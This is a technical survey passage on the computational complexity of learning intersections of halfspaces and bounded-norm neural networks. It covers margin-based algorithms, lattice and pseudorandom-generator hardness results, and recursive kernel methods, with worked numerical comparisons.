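In 2004 Klivans and Servedio improved on earlier work by Arriaga and Vempala on learning with a margin. Their algorithm represents the intersection as the sign of a single polynomial. If every score is at least $\gamma$ away from zero, a ratio of two polynomials of degree about $\log(1/\gamma)$ approximates the sign of the score. Adding the $k$ approximate signs and clearing the denominators gives one polynomial of degree $k\log(1/\gamma)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner first reduces the dimension to roughly $1/\gamma^2$ by random projection, then fits the polynomial as a halfspace over products of coordinates. The running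 time is $(k/\gamma)^{\tilde O(k\log(1/\gamma))}$. A different polynomial gives $(\log k/\gamma)^{\tilde O(\sqrt{1/\gamma}\,\log k)}$, which is faster when $k$ is large and the margin is not too small.

Gottlieb, Kaufman, Kontorovich and Nivasch (2021) gave an algorithm that outputs an intersection of somewhat more than $k$ halfspaces. It runs in time $m^{\tilde O(1/\gamma^2)}$ on $m$ examples because it searches through all lists of about $1/\gamma^2$ examples. They also proved a lower bound for proper learners, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Goel and Klivans (2019) gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ and $k^{O(1/\gamma)}$.

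A more recent approach adds small random noise to the inputs. If the margin is large, the noise rarely changes a label, and the noisy version of the target is smooth enough for a polynomial to approximate. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) proves sharper approximation bounds for such functions and uses them to reduce the number of examples needed.

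All of these running times are exponential in a power of $k$ or $1/\gamma$. When $k$ and $1/\gamma$ are both large enough polynomials in $d$, none of them is smaller than $2^d$.

### A random halfspace that fits a chosen sample

Patel and Vempala's algorithm runs in time

$$2^{O\left(\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\gamma)\,\log k}\right)}$$

times a polynomial in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\gamma$. It looks for a single halfspace that rejects some negative examples and almost no positive ones. Answering "negative" for everything that this halfspace rejects, and guessing on the rest, gives a weak predictor for boosting.

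To find a candidate, the algorithm draws a small number $M_-$ of negative examples and a very large number $M_+$ of positive ones. The weight vectors $w$ of length at most 1 that accept all the positives and reject all the negatives form a convex set, and known methods can draw a nearly uniform random point from it in polynomial time. The algorithm draws one such vector, tests it on fresh examples and starts again if it fails.

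This works only if one halfspace excludes all $M_-$ chosen negatives. Every negative example lies outside at least one of the $k$ halfspaces, so some halfspace excludes at least $1/k$ of them. With probability at least $k^{-M_-}$, that halfspace excludes all the chosen negatives. The algorithm cannot check whether this has happened, so it repeats the procedure about $k^{M_-}$ times.

Suppose now that it has happened. The set of candidates contains $w_1$, but it may also contain useless vectors that reject almost nothing besides the chosen negatives. Patel and Vempala compare the volumes of the two kinds, and this is where the margin enters. An input of length 1 changes its score by at most $\gamma$ when the weights move by a distance of $\gamma$. If $w_1$ has margin $\gamma$ on every chosen example, every vector within $\gamma$ of $w_1$ also classifies all of them correctly. After rescaling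 to length at most 1, the candidates therefore fill at least a fraction

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^d$$

of the unit ball.

The useless vectors fill much less. Call a vector bad if it rejects less than a fraction $500\,d\log(M_+)/M_+$ of all negative inputs. A bad vector rejects a random negative from the first test with probability at most

$$r = \frac{500\,k\,d\log M_+}{M_+},$$

so it survives all $M_-$ chosen negatives with probability at most $r^{M_-}$. On average, then, the surviving bad vectors fill at most a fraction $r^{M_-}$ of the ball. If this is well below $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$, a random candidate is probably good.

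By a VC dimension argument, any halfspace that accepts all $M_+$ sampled positives rejects at most a fraction $100\,d\log(M_+)/M_+$ of all positive inputs. The halfspace defined by a good vector rejects at least five times that fraction of the negatives, so if the two labels are equally common, at least five-sixths of the inputs it rejects are negative.

Take $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. The ball around $w_1$ fills at least $(1/101)^{10{,}000} \approx 2^{-66{,}582}$ of the unit ball. With 100 negatives, $r^{100}$ must be smaller than this, so $r$ must be below $2^{-666}$ and the algorithm needs more than $2^{666}$ positive examples. It also has to repeat the procedure $100^{100} \approx 2^{664}$ times. Changing the number of negatives shifts the cost from one to the other:

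| Negative examples per run | Repetitions | Positive examples, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2^{332}$ | $2^{1{,}332}$ |
| 100 | $2^{664}$ | $2^{666}$ |
| 200 | $2^{1{,}329}$ | $2^{333}$ |

The best balance is $M_- \approx \sqrt{d\log(1/\gamma)/\log k}$, which gives the square root in the running time. The balanced exponent grows slowly as the margin shrinks. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.0001 doubles the exponent 66,582 but raises the balanced exponent only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, to about 940.

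This calculation assumes that positive examples lie some distance inside the halfspace defined by $w_1$, which the definition of margin does not guarantee. The full proof therefore adds a threshold to the candidate, raising every score by between $\gamma/3$ and $2\gamma/3$. If the weights move by at most $\gamma/3$, positives then stay on the correct side, even those that were exactly on the boundary, and so do negatives that were $\gamma$ below it.

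The exponent of about 660 compares with 10,000 for an algorithm that takes time $2^d$. It is not an improvement over every earlier algorithm at this margin, however, because $1/\gamma$ happens to equal $\sqrt d$. Setting all constants to 1 and ignoring hidden logarithmic factors, the exponents of 2 for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$ are:

| Algorithm | $\gamma = 10^{-2}$ | $\gamma = 10^{-4}$ | $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ |
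|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Servedio, first bound | 8,800 | 26,500 | 53,000 |
| Klivans and Servedio, second bound | 620 | 10,600 | 151,000 |
| Goel and Klivans | 660 | 66,400 | 6.6 million |
| Patel and Vempala | 660 | 940 | 1,150 |

Klivans and Servedio define the margin as the distance to the boundary of the region. Data with margin $\gamma$ under this definition may have a margin of only $\gamma^2/2$ under Patel and Vempala's. The value in the last row depends on the margin only through its logarithm, so this difference raises it by at most about half.

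None of these running times is practical. With the constants in Patel and Vempala's proof and an accuracy parameter of 0.01, a single run in the example draws more than $2^{1{,}184}$ positive examples, while about 5 million examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. For large $k$, however, a much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist. At $k = \sqrt d$ and a margin of one over a polynomial in $d$, the running time of $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$ matches both the statistical query bound and Tiegel's lattice bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

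Patel and Vempala also handle data with no strict margin, such as most continuous distributions. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of inputs that the intersection rejects but that violate no halfspace constraint by more than $\gamma$. Their second algorithm achieves error $\eta + \varepsilon$ in time $2^{O(\sqrt{d\log(1/\gamma)\log(k/\varepsilon)})}$, again up to polynomial factors. It finds a halfspace whose rejected side is almost entirely negative, labels that side negative, discards it and repeats on what remains, instead of using ordinary boosting. It therefore outputs an intersection of halfspaces, usually many more than $k$. This algorithm covers mixtures of Gaussians like the pancakes in the lower bounds.

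### Two halfspaces

The lower bounds for improper learners are weak when $k$ is 2. Until 2026, no known algorithm learned intersections of two halfspaces under arbitrary distributions, without a margin, in time $2^{o(d)}$. Polynomials do not help in general, because Sherstov proved that some intersections of two halfspaces over $\{0,1\}^d$ can be written as the sign of a polynomial only if its degree is $\Omega(d)$. Alman and colleagues used a different approach to learn any Boolean function of $k$ halfspaces in time $2^{\sqrt d\,(\log d)^{O(k)}}$, with no margin assumption.

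The algorithm first creates a partial margin by applying the Forster transform, a rescaling of the data that spreads the points evenly over all directions, possibly after restricting them to a subspace. Then, for every unit vector $w$, at least a fraction $1/(4d)$ of the points have a score of at least $1/(2\sqrt d)$ in absolute value. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 1 point in 40,000 has a score of at least 0.005 in absolute value.

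For an intersection of two halfspaces, the algorithm next draws a random Gaussian vector $g$, which may point slightly towards $w_1$. If it does, and many points have a clearly positive score under $w_1$, those points are at least $d^{7/3}$ times as likely as points that $w_1$ rejects to land in the region where $g \cdot x$ exceeds a certain threshold. The first halfspace accepts nearly everything in that region, so the second halfspace alone determines nearly all the labels there, and linear programming can learn it. If the clear scores are mostly negative instead, the region on the opposite side contains almost only negative examples. Either way, the algorithm gets a weak predictor to boost by solving the credit assignment problem in one small region.

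The probability of a lucky $g$ is $2^{-\tilde O(\sqrt d)}$, which determines the running time. The constants in the proof are not optimised. With its parameters, the probability is about $d^{-50\sqrt d}$, which exceeds $2^{-d}$ only when $d$ is above about a million.

Klivans and Servedio's polynomials give an algorithm that learns an intersection of two halfspaces with margin $\gamma$ in time $d^{O(\log(1/\gamma))}$. Taking the constant in the exponent as 1, this is about $10^{27}$ steps for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. Algorithms of this kind use only correlational queries, which return the average of the label times some function of the input. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that any learner restricted to such queries needs $d^{\Omega(\log(1/\gamma))}$ time when $d$ is at most $1/\gamma^2$.

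Correlational queries give no information about the inputs considered separately from their labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues use that information to learn in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\gamma$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for distributions they call factorizable. A distribution is factorizable if the part of the input in the plane spanned by $w_1$ and $w_2$, which determines the label, is independent of the rest. The correlational lower bound holds even for these distributions.

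The algorithm searches for one direction close to the hidden plane. It then cuts the space into thin bands perpendicular to that direction. Within a band, the labels follow a quadratic test, which is easy to learn and gives a weak predictor. To find the direction, the algorithm compares the first three moments of the positive and negative examples (their averages and the averages of products of two and three coordinates). If these differ, gradient descent on the difference leads to the plane. If they nearly match, and the data have mean close to zero, the margin forces the inputs' third moments within the plane to be far from zero. The algorithm then multiplies the array of third moments by a random vector, which gives a matrix with an eigenvector close to the plane.

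Klivans and Servedio asked in 2004 whether a margin alone is enough to learn the intersection of two halfspaces in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\gamma$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2025. They also reported that there was no known superpolynomial statistical query lower bound, or any other hardness result for improper learners, for any constant number of halfspaces.

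## Two-layer networks of unlimited width and bounded norm

A learner for intersections of halfspaces has to find a fixed number of hyperplanes at once, while a learner for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width may use any number of units, provided the weights stay small. The amount of data needed does not grow with the width. Learning these networks is still at least as hard as learning intersections of halfspaces, because networks of moderate norm can compute such intersections. This holds even though the class is convex under suitable norms, which often makes optimisation tractable.

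### Weight decay as an ℓ1 penalty

Weight decay charges each hidden unit $\|w_j\|_2^2 + a_j^2$, where $w_j$ holds its incoming weights and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. Because $s^2 + t^2 \ge 2st$, with equality when $s = t$, the charge is at least $2|a_j|\|w_j\|_2$. Rescaling a unit does not change the function, so every unit can reach this minimum. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that, over all two-layer ReLU networks computing a given function,

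$$\min \sum_j \left(\|w_j\|_2^2 + a_j^2\right) = 2\,\min_{\|w_j\|_2 \le 1} \sum_j |a_j| .$$

For example, if a unit has incoming weights $(3, 0)$ and outgoing weight 1, its squared weights sum to 10. If we rescale the unit so that the incoming weight vector and the outgoing weight both have norm $\sqrt3$, the sum falls to 6, which is twice the product of the two norms, $\sqrt3 \cdot \sqrt3 = 3$.

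The squared penalty on all the weights is therefore an $\ell_1$ penalty on the output weights, and $\ell_1$ penalties tend to set most coefficients to exactly zero. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) points out that with $m$ training examples, some optimal network has at most $m$ hidden units, even if the width is unlimited. But those units are not known in advance.

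A squared penalty on the output weights alone would avoid this problem. With a fixed infinite layer of random units, it gives a kernel method, which runs in polynomial time. But the resulting class is smaller and in general does not contain even a single ReLU unit. The $\ell_1$ class contains every such unit at norm 1, and Bach shows that learning with it can take less data when the target has simple structure. If the target is a network of $k$ units, the excess error falls as $k\sqrt{d/m}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Without such structure, the bound on the excess error falls only as $m^{-1/(d+3)}$, up to a logarithm. For $d = 100$, halving that bound takes about $2^{103}$ times as much data.

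### Convex in functions but not in weights

The training error of a two-layer network is not a convex function of its weights. The network $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ has units with incoming weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and outgoing weights $1$ and $-1$. Listing the units in the opposite order gives a different point in weight space but the same function. Halfway between the two points, both units have incoming weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and outgoing weight 0, so the network outputs zero everywhere. If the original network perfectly fits data whose labels are not all zero, both points have zero training error but their midpoint has positive training error.

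Averaging the functions instead of the weights avoids this. Placing two networks side by side and halving their output weights gives a network that computes the average, and its $\ell_1$ norm is at most the larger of the two original norms. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the same construction works for two-layer networks under the $\ell_{p,q}$ norms whenever $1/p + 1/q \le 1$. The bound on the data needed is independent of width when $1/p + 1/q \ge 1$. A norm with both properties therefore has $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which holds for the Frobenius norm ($p = q = 2$) and the per-unit $\ell_1$ norm ($p = 1$, $q = \infty$). For three or more layers, only the per-unit $\ell_1$ norm has both properties.

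### Adding one unit at a time

Convexity suggests a simple training method, known as the Frank–Wolfe or conditional gradient algorithm. Let every unit have incoming weights of length 1, and let $B$ limit the sum of the absolute output weights. Starting from the zero function, step $t$ does the following:

1. For each example, compute a target weight $g_i$, which measures how much the loss would fall if the prediction on $x_i$ rose slightly. For squared error, $g_i$ is the residual $y_i - f(x_i)$.
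2. Find the vector $v$ of length 1 for which $\left|\sum_i g_i \max(0, v \cdot x_i)\right|$ is largest.
3. Multiply all existing output weights by $1 - \rho$, where $\rho = 2/(t+1)$, and add $v$ as a new unit with output weight $\rho B$ or $-\rho B$.

The output weights never exceed $B$ in total, because $(1-\rho)B + \rho B = B$. For inputs of length at most 1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, Bach's general rate gives an excess of at most $8B^2/(t+1)$ after $t$ steps. With $B = 10$, about 8,000 steps are enough to bring the excess down to 0.1.

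The number of steps is modest, so the running time depends on step 2, which is to find the single ReLU that best matches a weighted target. If the learner knew which examples activate the best unit, the sum would be linear in $v$ and the problem would be easy. But 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions allow about $10^{240}$ sets of active examples. For fixed $d$, the number of sets is polynomial in $m$, but the degree grows with $d$. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that trains any ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs and units to optimality, if each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit.

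An approximate answer to step 2 would be enough. Bach shows that if a subroutine always found a unit scoring at least half the maximum, a modified version of the algorithm would do at least as well as the best network of norm $B/2$, so doubling the norm budget would make up for the approximation. But no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP. With threshold units instead of ReLUs, step 2 means finding the halfspace with the lowest weighted error, which is the proper agnostic problem from the first section and just as hard. A reduction by Livni and colleagues extends this hardness to ReLUs.

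Bach also tried replacing step 2 with easier convex problems. This algorithm ran in polynomial time, but its guarantee required a number of examples exponential in $d$. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could avoid this exponential dependence.

The hardness of step 2 concerns only one method, and an improper learner might never need to find the best ReLU. To rule out all efficient learners, one has to show that the class contains functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

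### Turning an intersection into a network

Neyshabur and colleagues do this with intersections of halfspaces. Let the inputs $x$ and the weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ have $d$ entries of $\pm1$, and let the intersection accept $x$ when $w_i \cdot x > 0$ for every $i$. Every score $w_i \cdot x$ is an integer, so

$$\max(0,\, w_i \cdot x) - \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x - 1)$$

is exactly 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each halfspace therefore takes two ReLUs.

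The printed proof adds up these $k$ differences and stops there. The result is a count between 0 and $k$, which is never negative, so its sign does not give the label. Doubling the count and adding an output bias of $-(2k-1)$ fixes this:

$$f(x) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\max(0,\, w_i \cdot x) - \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x - 1)\Big) - (2k - 1).$$

If all $k$ tests succeed, $f(x) = 2k - (2k-1) = 1$. If one fails, $f(x) = 2(k-1) - (2k-1) = -1$, and further failures make $f(x)$ more negative. The network therefore computes the intersection with margin 1.

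Take $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, and treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In each pair, one unit has incoming $\ell_1$ norm 100 and the other has 101. All ten outgoing weights have absolute value 2, so the units contribute $5 \times 2 \times (100 + 101) = 2{,}010$ to the path norm. The output bias adds 9, for a total of 2,019, or $4kd + 4k - 1$ in general. Rescaling the units brings the per-unit $\ell_1$ norm to the same value. Dividing the margin of 1 by this norm gives about 0.0005. Neyshabur and colleagues state a cruder bound of $4dk^2$, or 10,000 here, which covers every choice of $p$ at once. Under weight decay, the sum of squared weights after rescaling is about 419.

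We can now compare the data that this network needs with the time it takes to find it. There are at most $2^{kd}$ such intersections, so the counting bound for finite classes applies. The margin bound applies too, in the version by Golowich and colleagues that grows slowly with depth. For the running time, Patel and Vempala show that their algorithm learns intersections of halfspaces with integer weights of size at most $W$ on $\pm1$ inputs in time

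$$2^{O\left(\sqrt{d\,\log(dW)\,\log k}\right)},$$

up to polynomial factors. Here $W = 1$, and the table sets the constant in the exponent to 1.

| | $d = 100$, $k = 5$ | $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 2,019 | 4 million |
| Examples for 1% error, by counting | 35,000 | 69 million |
| Examples for 20% error, by the norm | 12 billion | $8 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Steps to try every intersection | $2^{500}$ | $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ |
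| Steps at Patel and Vempala's rate | $2^{39}$ | $2^{940}$ |

The guarantee from the norm is much weaker than the one from counting because it must hold for every network of that norm, including networks that compute nothing like an intersection. Both sample sizes are polynomial in $d$ and $k$, but the running times are not. At the smaller size, $2^{39}$ steps would be feasible, but with the constants from the proof the guarantee for $d = 100$ exceeds $2^{100}$, the number of possible inputs.

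### Norms at which learning becomes hard

A learner whose running time is polynomial in $d$ and in the norm would also learn intersections of polynomially many halfspaces in polynomial time, since their norm is only about $4kd$. This holds for improper learners as well. Neyshabur and colleagues state the consequence as Corollary 8, in two versions:

- If a strong assumption about random logical constraints holds, no efficient algorithm learns two-layer networks with unit margin once their per-unit $\ell_1$ norm grows faster than $d$, for example as $d \log d$.
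- If finding the shortest vector in certain lattices is hard, the same is true at norm $d^{1+\epsilon}$ for any constant $\epsilon > 0$.

Corollary 11 gives the same two results for weight decay. The thresholds on the sum of squared weights are $\sqrt d$ and $d^{1/2+\epsilon}$, because a vector with $d$ entries of $\pm1$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$.

The version based on random constraints no longer has any support, because Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted its assumption about a year after the assumption was published, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) recounts. The lattice version still stands. It uses Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, whose halfspaces have integer weights of polynomial size instead of $\pm1$, but repeating each input coordinate often enough converts these weights to $\pm1$.

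Results that replaced the refuted one concern DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs and can be represented by networks of even smaller norm. If a term is an AND of $s$ literals, each equal to $\pm1$, their sum is $s$ when the term is true and at most $s - 2$ otherwise. One ReLU with bias $-(s-1)$ therefore outputs 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up these outputs, doubling and subtracting 1 gives a network that is at least 1 when the formula is true and $-1$ when it is false. A formula with $S$ literals in total has a network with path norm below $4S$.

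Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that learning DNF formulas is hard once the number of terms grows faster than $\log d$, assuming that random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute. Each term has at most $d$ literals, so networks become hard to learn once the norm grows faster than $d\log d$.

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, bring the threshold back to $d$, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns a secret seed of $n$ bits into $n^s$ output bits, computing each one by applying a fixed rule to $\ell$ randomly chosen seed bits, where $\ell$ is a constant. In the corresponding learning problem, each input encodes one choice of $\ell$ positions, using $d = \ell n$ bits to mark which seed bit fills each slot, and the label is the resulting output bit.

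Once the seed is fixed, the label is a DNF formula with one term for each of the at most $2^\ell$ patterns of seed bits on which the rule outputs 1. Each term checks that no slot contains a seed bit with the wrong value. A learner for such formulas would predict the generator's output, whereas random labels are unpredictable. The norm is at most $4 \cdot 2^\ell d$, a constant times $d$. A learner with a larger polynomial running time may need more examples than the generator provides, and ruling it out then requires a generator with larger $s$ and possibly larger $\ell$. The number of terms must therefore grow with $d$, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

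| Assumption | Norm above which learning is hard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strong random-constraint assumption | $d$ | Refuted |
| Random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute | $d\log d$ | Open |
| Local pseudorandom generators exist | $d$ | Open |
| Short lattice vectors are hard to find | $d^{1+\epsilon}$ | Open |

Daniely and Vardi also show, under a stronger assumption about one particular generator, that learning networks with a constant number $k$ of hidden units takes time at least of order $d^{\beta k}$ for some constant $\beta$. A conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett implies that $\beta$ can be $1/11$, in which case learning networks with 110 hidden units would take time at least of order $d^{10}$.

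### Norms smaller than the dimension

Neyshabur and colleagues observed that their corollaries do not rule out an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ when the norm grows more slowly than $d$. But the threshold near $d$ depends on how many of the inputs matter, because adding irrelevant inputs to a hard problem raises $d$ without changing the norm. For example, if a formula over 100 variables has 10,000 literals in total, its network has norm below 40,000. If we add constant inputs until there are $100^4$, or 100 million, the number of literals is only the square root of the dimension. The padded problem is as hard as the original, because a learner that takes time polynomial in $100^4$ also takes time polynomial in 100.

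Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use an argument of this kind to show that DNF formulas with $d^\epsilon$ literals are hard to learn for every constant $\epsilon > 0$. By the construction above, two-layer networks are then hard to learn at norm $4d^\epsilon$. Padding has the same effect on the lattice version of Corollary 8. These results leave room for an algorithm polynomial in $d$ only at norms that grow more slowly than every fixed power of $d$, such as powers of $\log d$.

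Even there, stronger assumptions would rule out polynomial-time learning in some cases. The best known algorithm for learning polynomial-size DNF formulas over $n$ variables takes time $2^{\tilde O(n^{1/3})}$. Suppose every algorithm for this problem takes time at least $2^{n^\delta}$ for some constant $\delta > 0$, and pad the input to dimension $d = 2^{n^{\delta/2}}$. The norm is then only a power of $\log d$, but a learner running in time polynomial in $d$ would beat the assumed lower bound. This argument does not apply when the norm stays constant as $d$ grows.

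Some networks above these thresholds can be learned in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent of the running time is a power of $\log d$. *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces*, by Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, gives such an algorithm for any Boolean function of up to $(\log d)^c$ halfspaces, for any constant $c$, with integer weights of polynomial size and any distribution on $\pm1$ inputs. For example, it learns intersections of $(\log d)^2$ halfspaces with $\pm1$ weights, which have norm about $4d(\log d)^2$, above every threshold in the table except the lattice one. It does not cover every network of that norm, because the class also contains padded copies of smaller problems with many more halfspaces.

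## Deep networks with constant norm and constant margin

The hardness results for two-layer networks all require a norm that grows with the input dimension $d$. When the norm bound $B$ and the depth $L$ stay fixed as $d$ grows, networks of any width can be learned in time polynomial in $d$ under any input distribution. However, the running time of the known algorithms grows at least exponentially in $B$ or in $1/\gamma$, and under lattice assumptions no algorithm can make that dependence polynomial.

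Throughout, inputs have Euclidean length at most 1. The weights entering each unit of the first hidden layer have $\ell_2$ norm at most $B$, and those entering every later unit, including the output, have $\ell_1$ norm at most $B$. A network of depth $L$ has $L-1$ hidden layers.

### A kernel for each depth

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, extended the kernel method for a single halfspace to deep networks. They begin with

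$$K_1(x, x') = \frac{1}{2 - x \cdot x'},$$

which is half the kernel from the halfspace case. It is again the inner product of two infinite lists of products of coordinates, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x')$, now with the products of degree $j$ scaled by $2^{-(j+1)/2}$. Since $K_1(x,x)$ is at most 1, the list $\psi(x)$ also has length at most 1, so one can apply $\psi$ to it again. The list $\psi(\psi(x))$ contains products of products, and the inner product of two such lists is $1/(2 - K_1(x,x'))$. Repeating the step gives one kernel per hidden layer:

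$$K_p(x,x') = \frac{1}{2 - K_{p-1}(x,x')}, \qquad K_0(x,x') = x \cdot x'.$$

For two inputs with $x \cdot x' = 0.6$, the first three kernels give 0.714, 0.778 and 0.818. For perpendicular inputs they give 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The similarity between any two distinct inputs increases with depth. Each extra layer takes one more division to compute, even though the underlying feature lists are infinite.

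To compete with networks of depth $L$, the learner uses $K_{L-1}$ and looks for a predictor $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_{L-1}(x_i, x)$ with the lowest average loss on the $m$ examples, subject to

$$\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K_{L-1}(x_i, x_j) \le F^2.$$

For a convex loss, this is a convex problem in $m$ unknowns, as in the halfspace case, and about $F^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough. The dimension $d$ affects only the time to compute $x \cdot x'$.

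### Why the kernel class contains the networks

We still need an $F$ large enough that the class includes every network with norm bound $B$. Suppose the activation function has a power series $\sigma(a) = \sum_j \beta_j a^j$ that converges for every $a$.

1. A unit in the first hidden layer has a score $v \cdot x$ with $\|v\|_2 \le B$.
2. Its output is $\sum_j \beta_j (v \cdot x)^j$. Each power of $v \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, so the output is a linear function of $\psi(x)$. Undoing the scaling of the products gives this function a squared norm of $\sum_j 2^{j+1}\beta_j^2\|v\|_2^{2j}$.
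3. A unit in the next layer adds up such outputs with weights whose absolute values sum to at most $B$. The norm of the sum is at most $B$ times the largest norm among them, however many there are. The new score therefore has norm at most $H(B)$, where

$$H(\lambda) = B\sqrt{\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 2^{j+1}\beta_j^2\lambda^{2j}}.$$

4. The next layer repeats the argument with $\psi(x)$ in place of $x$ and $H(B)$ in place of the first $B$.

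After $L-1$ hidden layers, the network's output is a linear function of the final list, with norm at most $F = H(H(\cdots H(B)))$, where $H$ appears $L-1$ times. The third step uses the $\ell_1$ bound to make the result independent of the width.

The learner's expected loss is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best network's, for any distribution and with arbitrarily noisy labels. The number of examples is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $F$, and the running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $F$ and $d$. The learner is improper because it outputs a sum of kernel values, not a network.

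### What the norm costs

The size of $F$ depends on the activation. For units that square their score, $F$ is $2\sqrt2\,B^3$ with one hidden layer and at most $(2B)^{2^L-1}$ in general, which is polynomial in $B$ at any fixed depth. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) earlier treated such a network as a polynomial and fitted all its coefficients. With two hidden layers and 784 inputs, the size of a small digit image, that method involves about 380 billion products of four coordinates, which the kernel avoids writing down.

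Sigmoid-like units are much more expensive. Zhang, Lee and Jordan analyse $\sigma(a) = \frac12(1 + \text{erf}(\sqrt\pi a))$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and closely resembles the sigmoid. Its power series converges everywhere, but a function that flattens out needs large terms of high degree that nearly cancel. The norm adds up the squares of the coefficients, so the cancellation doesn't help, and $F$ grows roughly as $e^{2\pi B^2}$. Summing the series for one hidden layer gives the following values, with the number of examples that brings the Rademacher complexity down to 0.1:

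| $B$ | $F$, squaring units | Examples | $F$, erf units | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 800 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 23 | 51,200 | $3.2 \times 10^9$ | $10^{21}$ |
| 3 | 76 | 583,200 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{48}$ |

A second hidden layer applies $H$ to a number that is already large. Even at $B = 1$, $F$ has more than 2,700 digits for two hidden layers of erf units. The running time is polynomial in $d$, but the constant factor is too large to be practical beyond the smallest cases.

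The method can still work well as a practical classifier, because the learner may simply choose a moderate $F$ and see how well it does. Zhang, Lee and Jordan's 2015 preprint of the same paper tests this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on three harder variants. They trained on 10,000 images with $F = 100$ and compared the kernels for one and four hidden layers with an ordinary network of 500 hidden units and with LeNet5, a convolutional network designed for digits. The error rates on 50,000 test images were:

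| | Basic | Rotated | Image background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 units | 4.98% | 14.72% | 28.68% | 63.91% |
| LeNet5 | 2.08% | 9.27% | 9.35% | 32.36% |
| Kernel, one hidden layer | 3.31% | 9.71% | 22.39% | 53.72% |
| Kernel, four hidden layers | 3.08% | 8.78% | 22.13% | 52.94% |

The kernels beat the ordinary network throughout but lost badly to LeNet5 on digits with image backgrounds. These results are a weak test of the theorem. With $F = 100$, its guarantee covers one-hidden-layer erf networks only up to $B$ of about 1.1, so it explains almost none of the kernels' success.

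### No method is polynomial in the norm

Zhang, Lee and Jordan proved that no algorithm has a running time polynomial in $B$ for any sigmoid-like or ReLU-like activation, if Klivans and Sherstov's lattice-based result on intersections of halfspaces holds. An activation $\sigma$ is sigmoid-like if it never decreases and approaches 0 and 1 at least at a polynomial rate. It is ReLU-like if $\sigma(a) - \sigma(a-1)$ is sigmoid-like, as is the case for the ReLU.

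The proof writes an intersection of $k$ halfspaces as a network with one hidden layer, as Neyshabur and colleagues do with pairs of ReLUs, but with one sigmoid-like unit per halfspace. Every score is at least 1/2 away from zero, so multiplying the incoming weights by a large enough factor pushes each unit's output to within $1/(4k)$ of 1 if the test succeeds, or of 0 if it fails. The network is

$$f(x) = 4\sum_{i=1}^k \sigma(\text{score}_i) - (4k - 2).$$

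This is at least 1 if every test succeeds and at most $-1$ otherwise, and the norm is polynomial in $d$. As with the earlier construction, a learner that runs in time polynomial in $d$ and $B$ would therefore break the lattice assumption.

For $d = 100$, $k = 5$ and weights of $\pm1$, this network with erf units needs a $B$ of about 132. The kernel method's $F$ is then above $10^{47{,}000}$, whereas an exhaustive search would cover only $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, intersections of this kind. The kernel method therefore doesn't help at the norms where learning becomes hard.

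The theorem rules out a running time polynomial in $B$ but leaves a wide gap below $e^{2\pi B^2}$. Tiegel's lower bound of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$ for learning intersections of $\sqrt d$ halfspaces narrows this gap. The corresponding norm $B$ is polynomial in $d$, so under Tiegel's lattice assumption every learner needs time at least $2^{B^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

### ReLU units

The ReLU has no power series because of its kink at zero, so the recursive kernel class does not contain ReLU networks. Zhang, Lee and Jordan used a smoothed version instead. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* extends its polynomial approximation of the true ReLU from a single unit to whole networks. The approximation errors can build up through the layers, but with $h$ hidden layers, an error of at most $\varepsilon/(hB^h)$ at each unit changes the network's output by at most $\varepsilon$.

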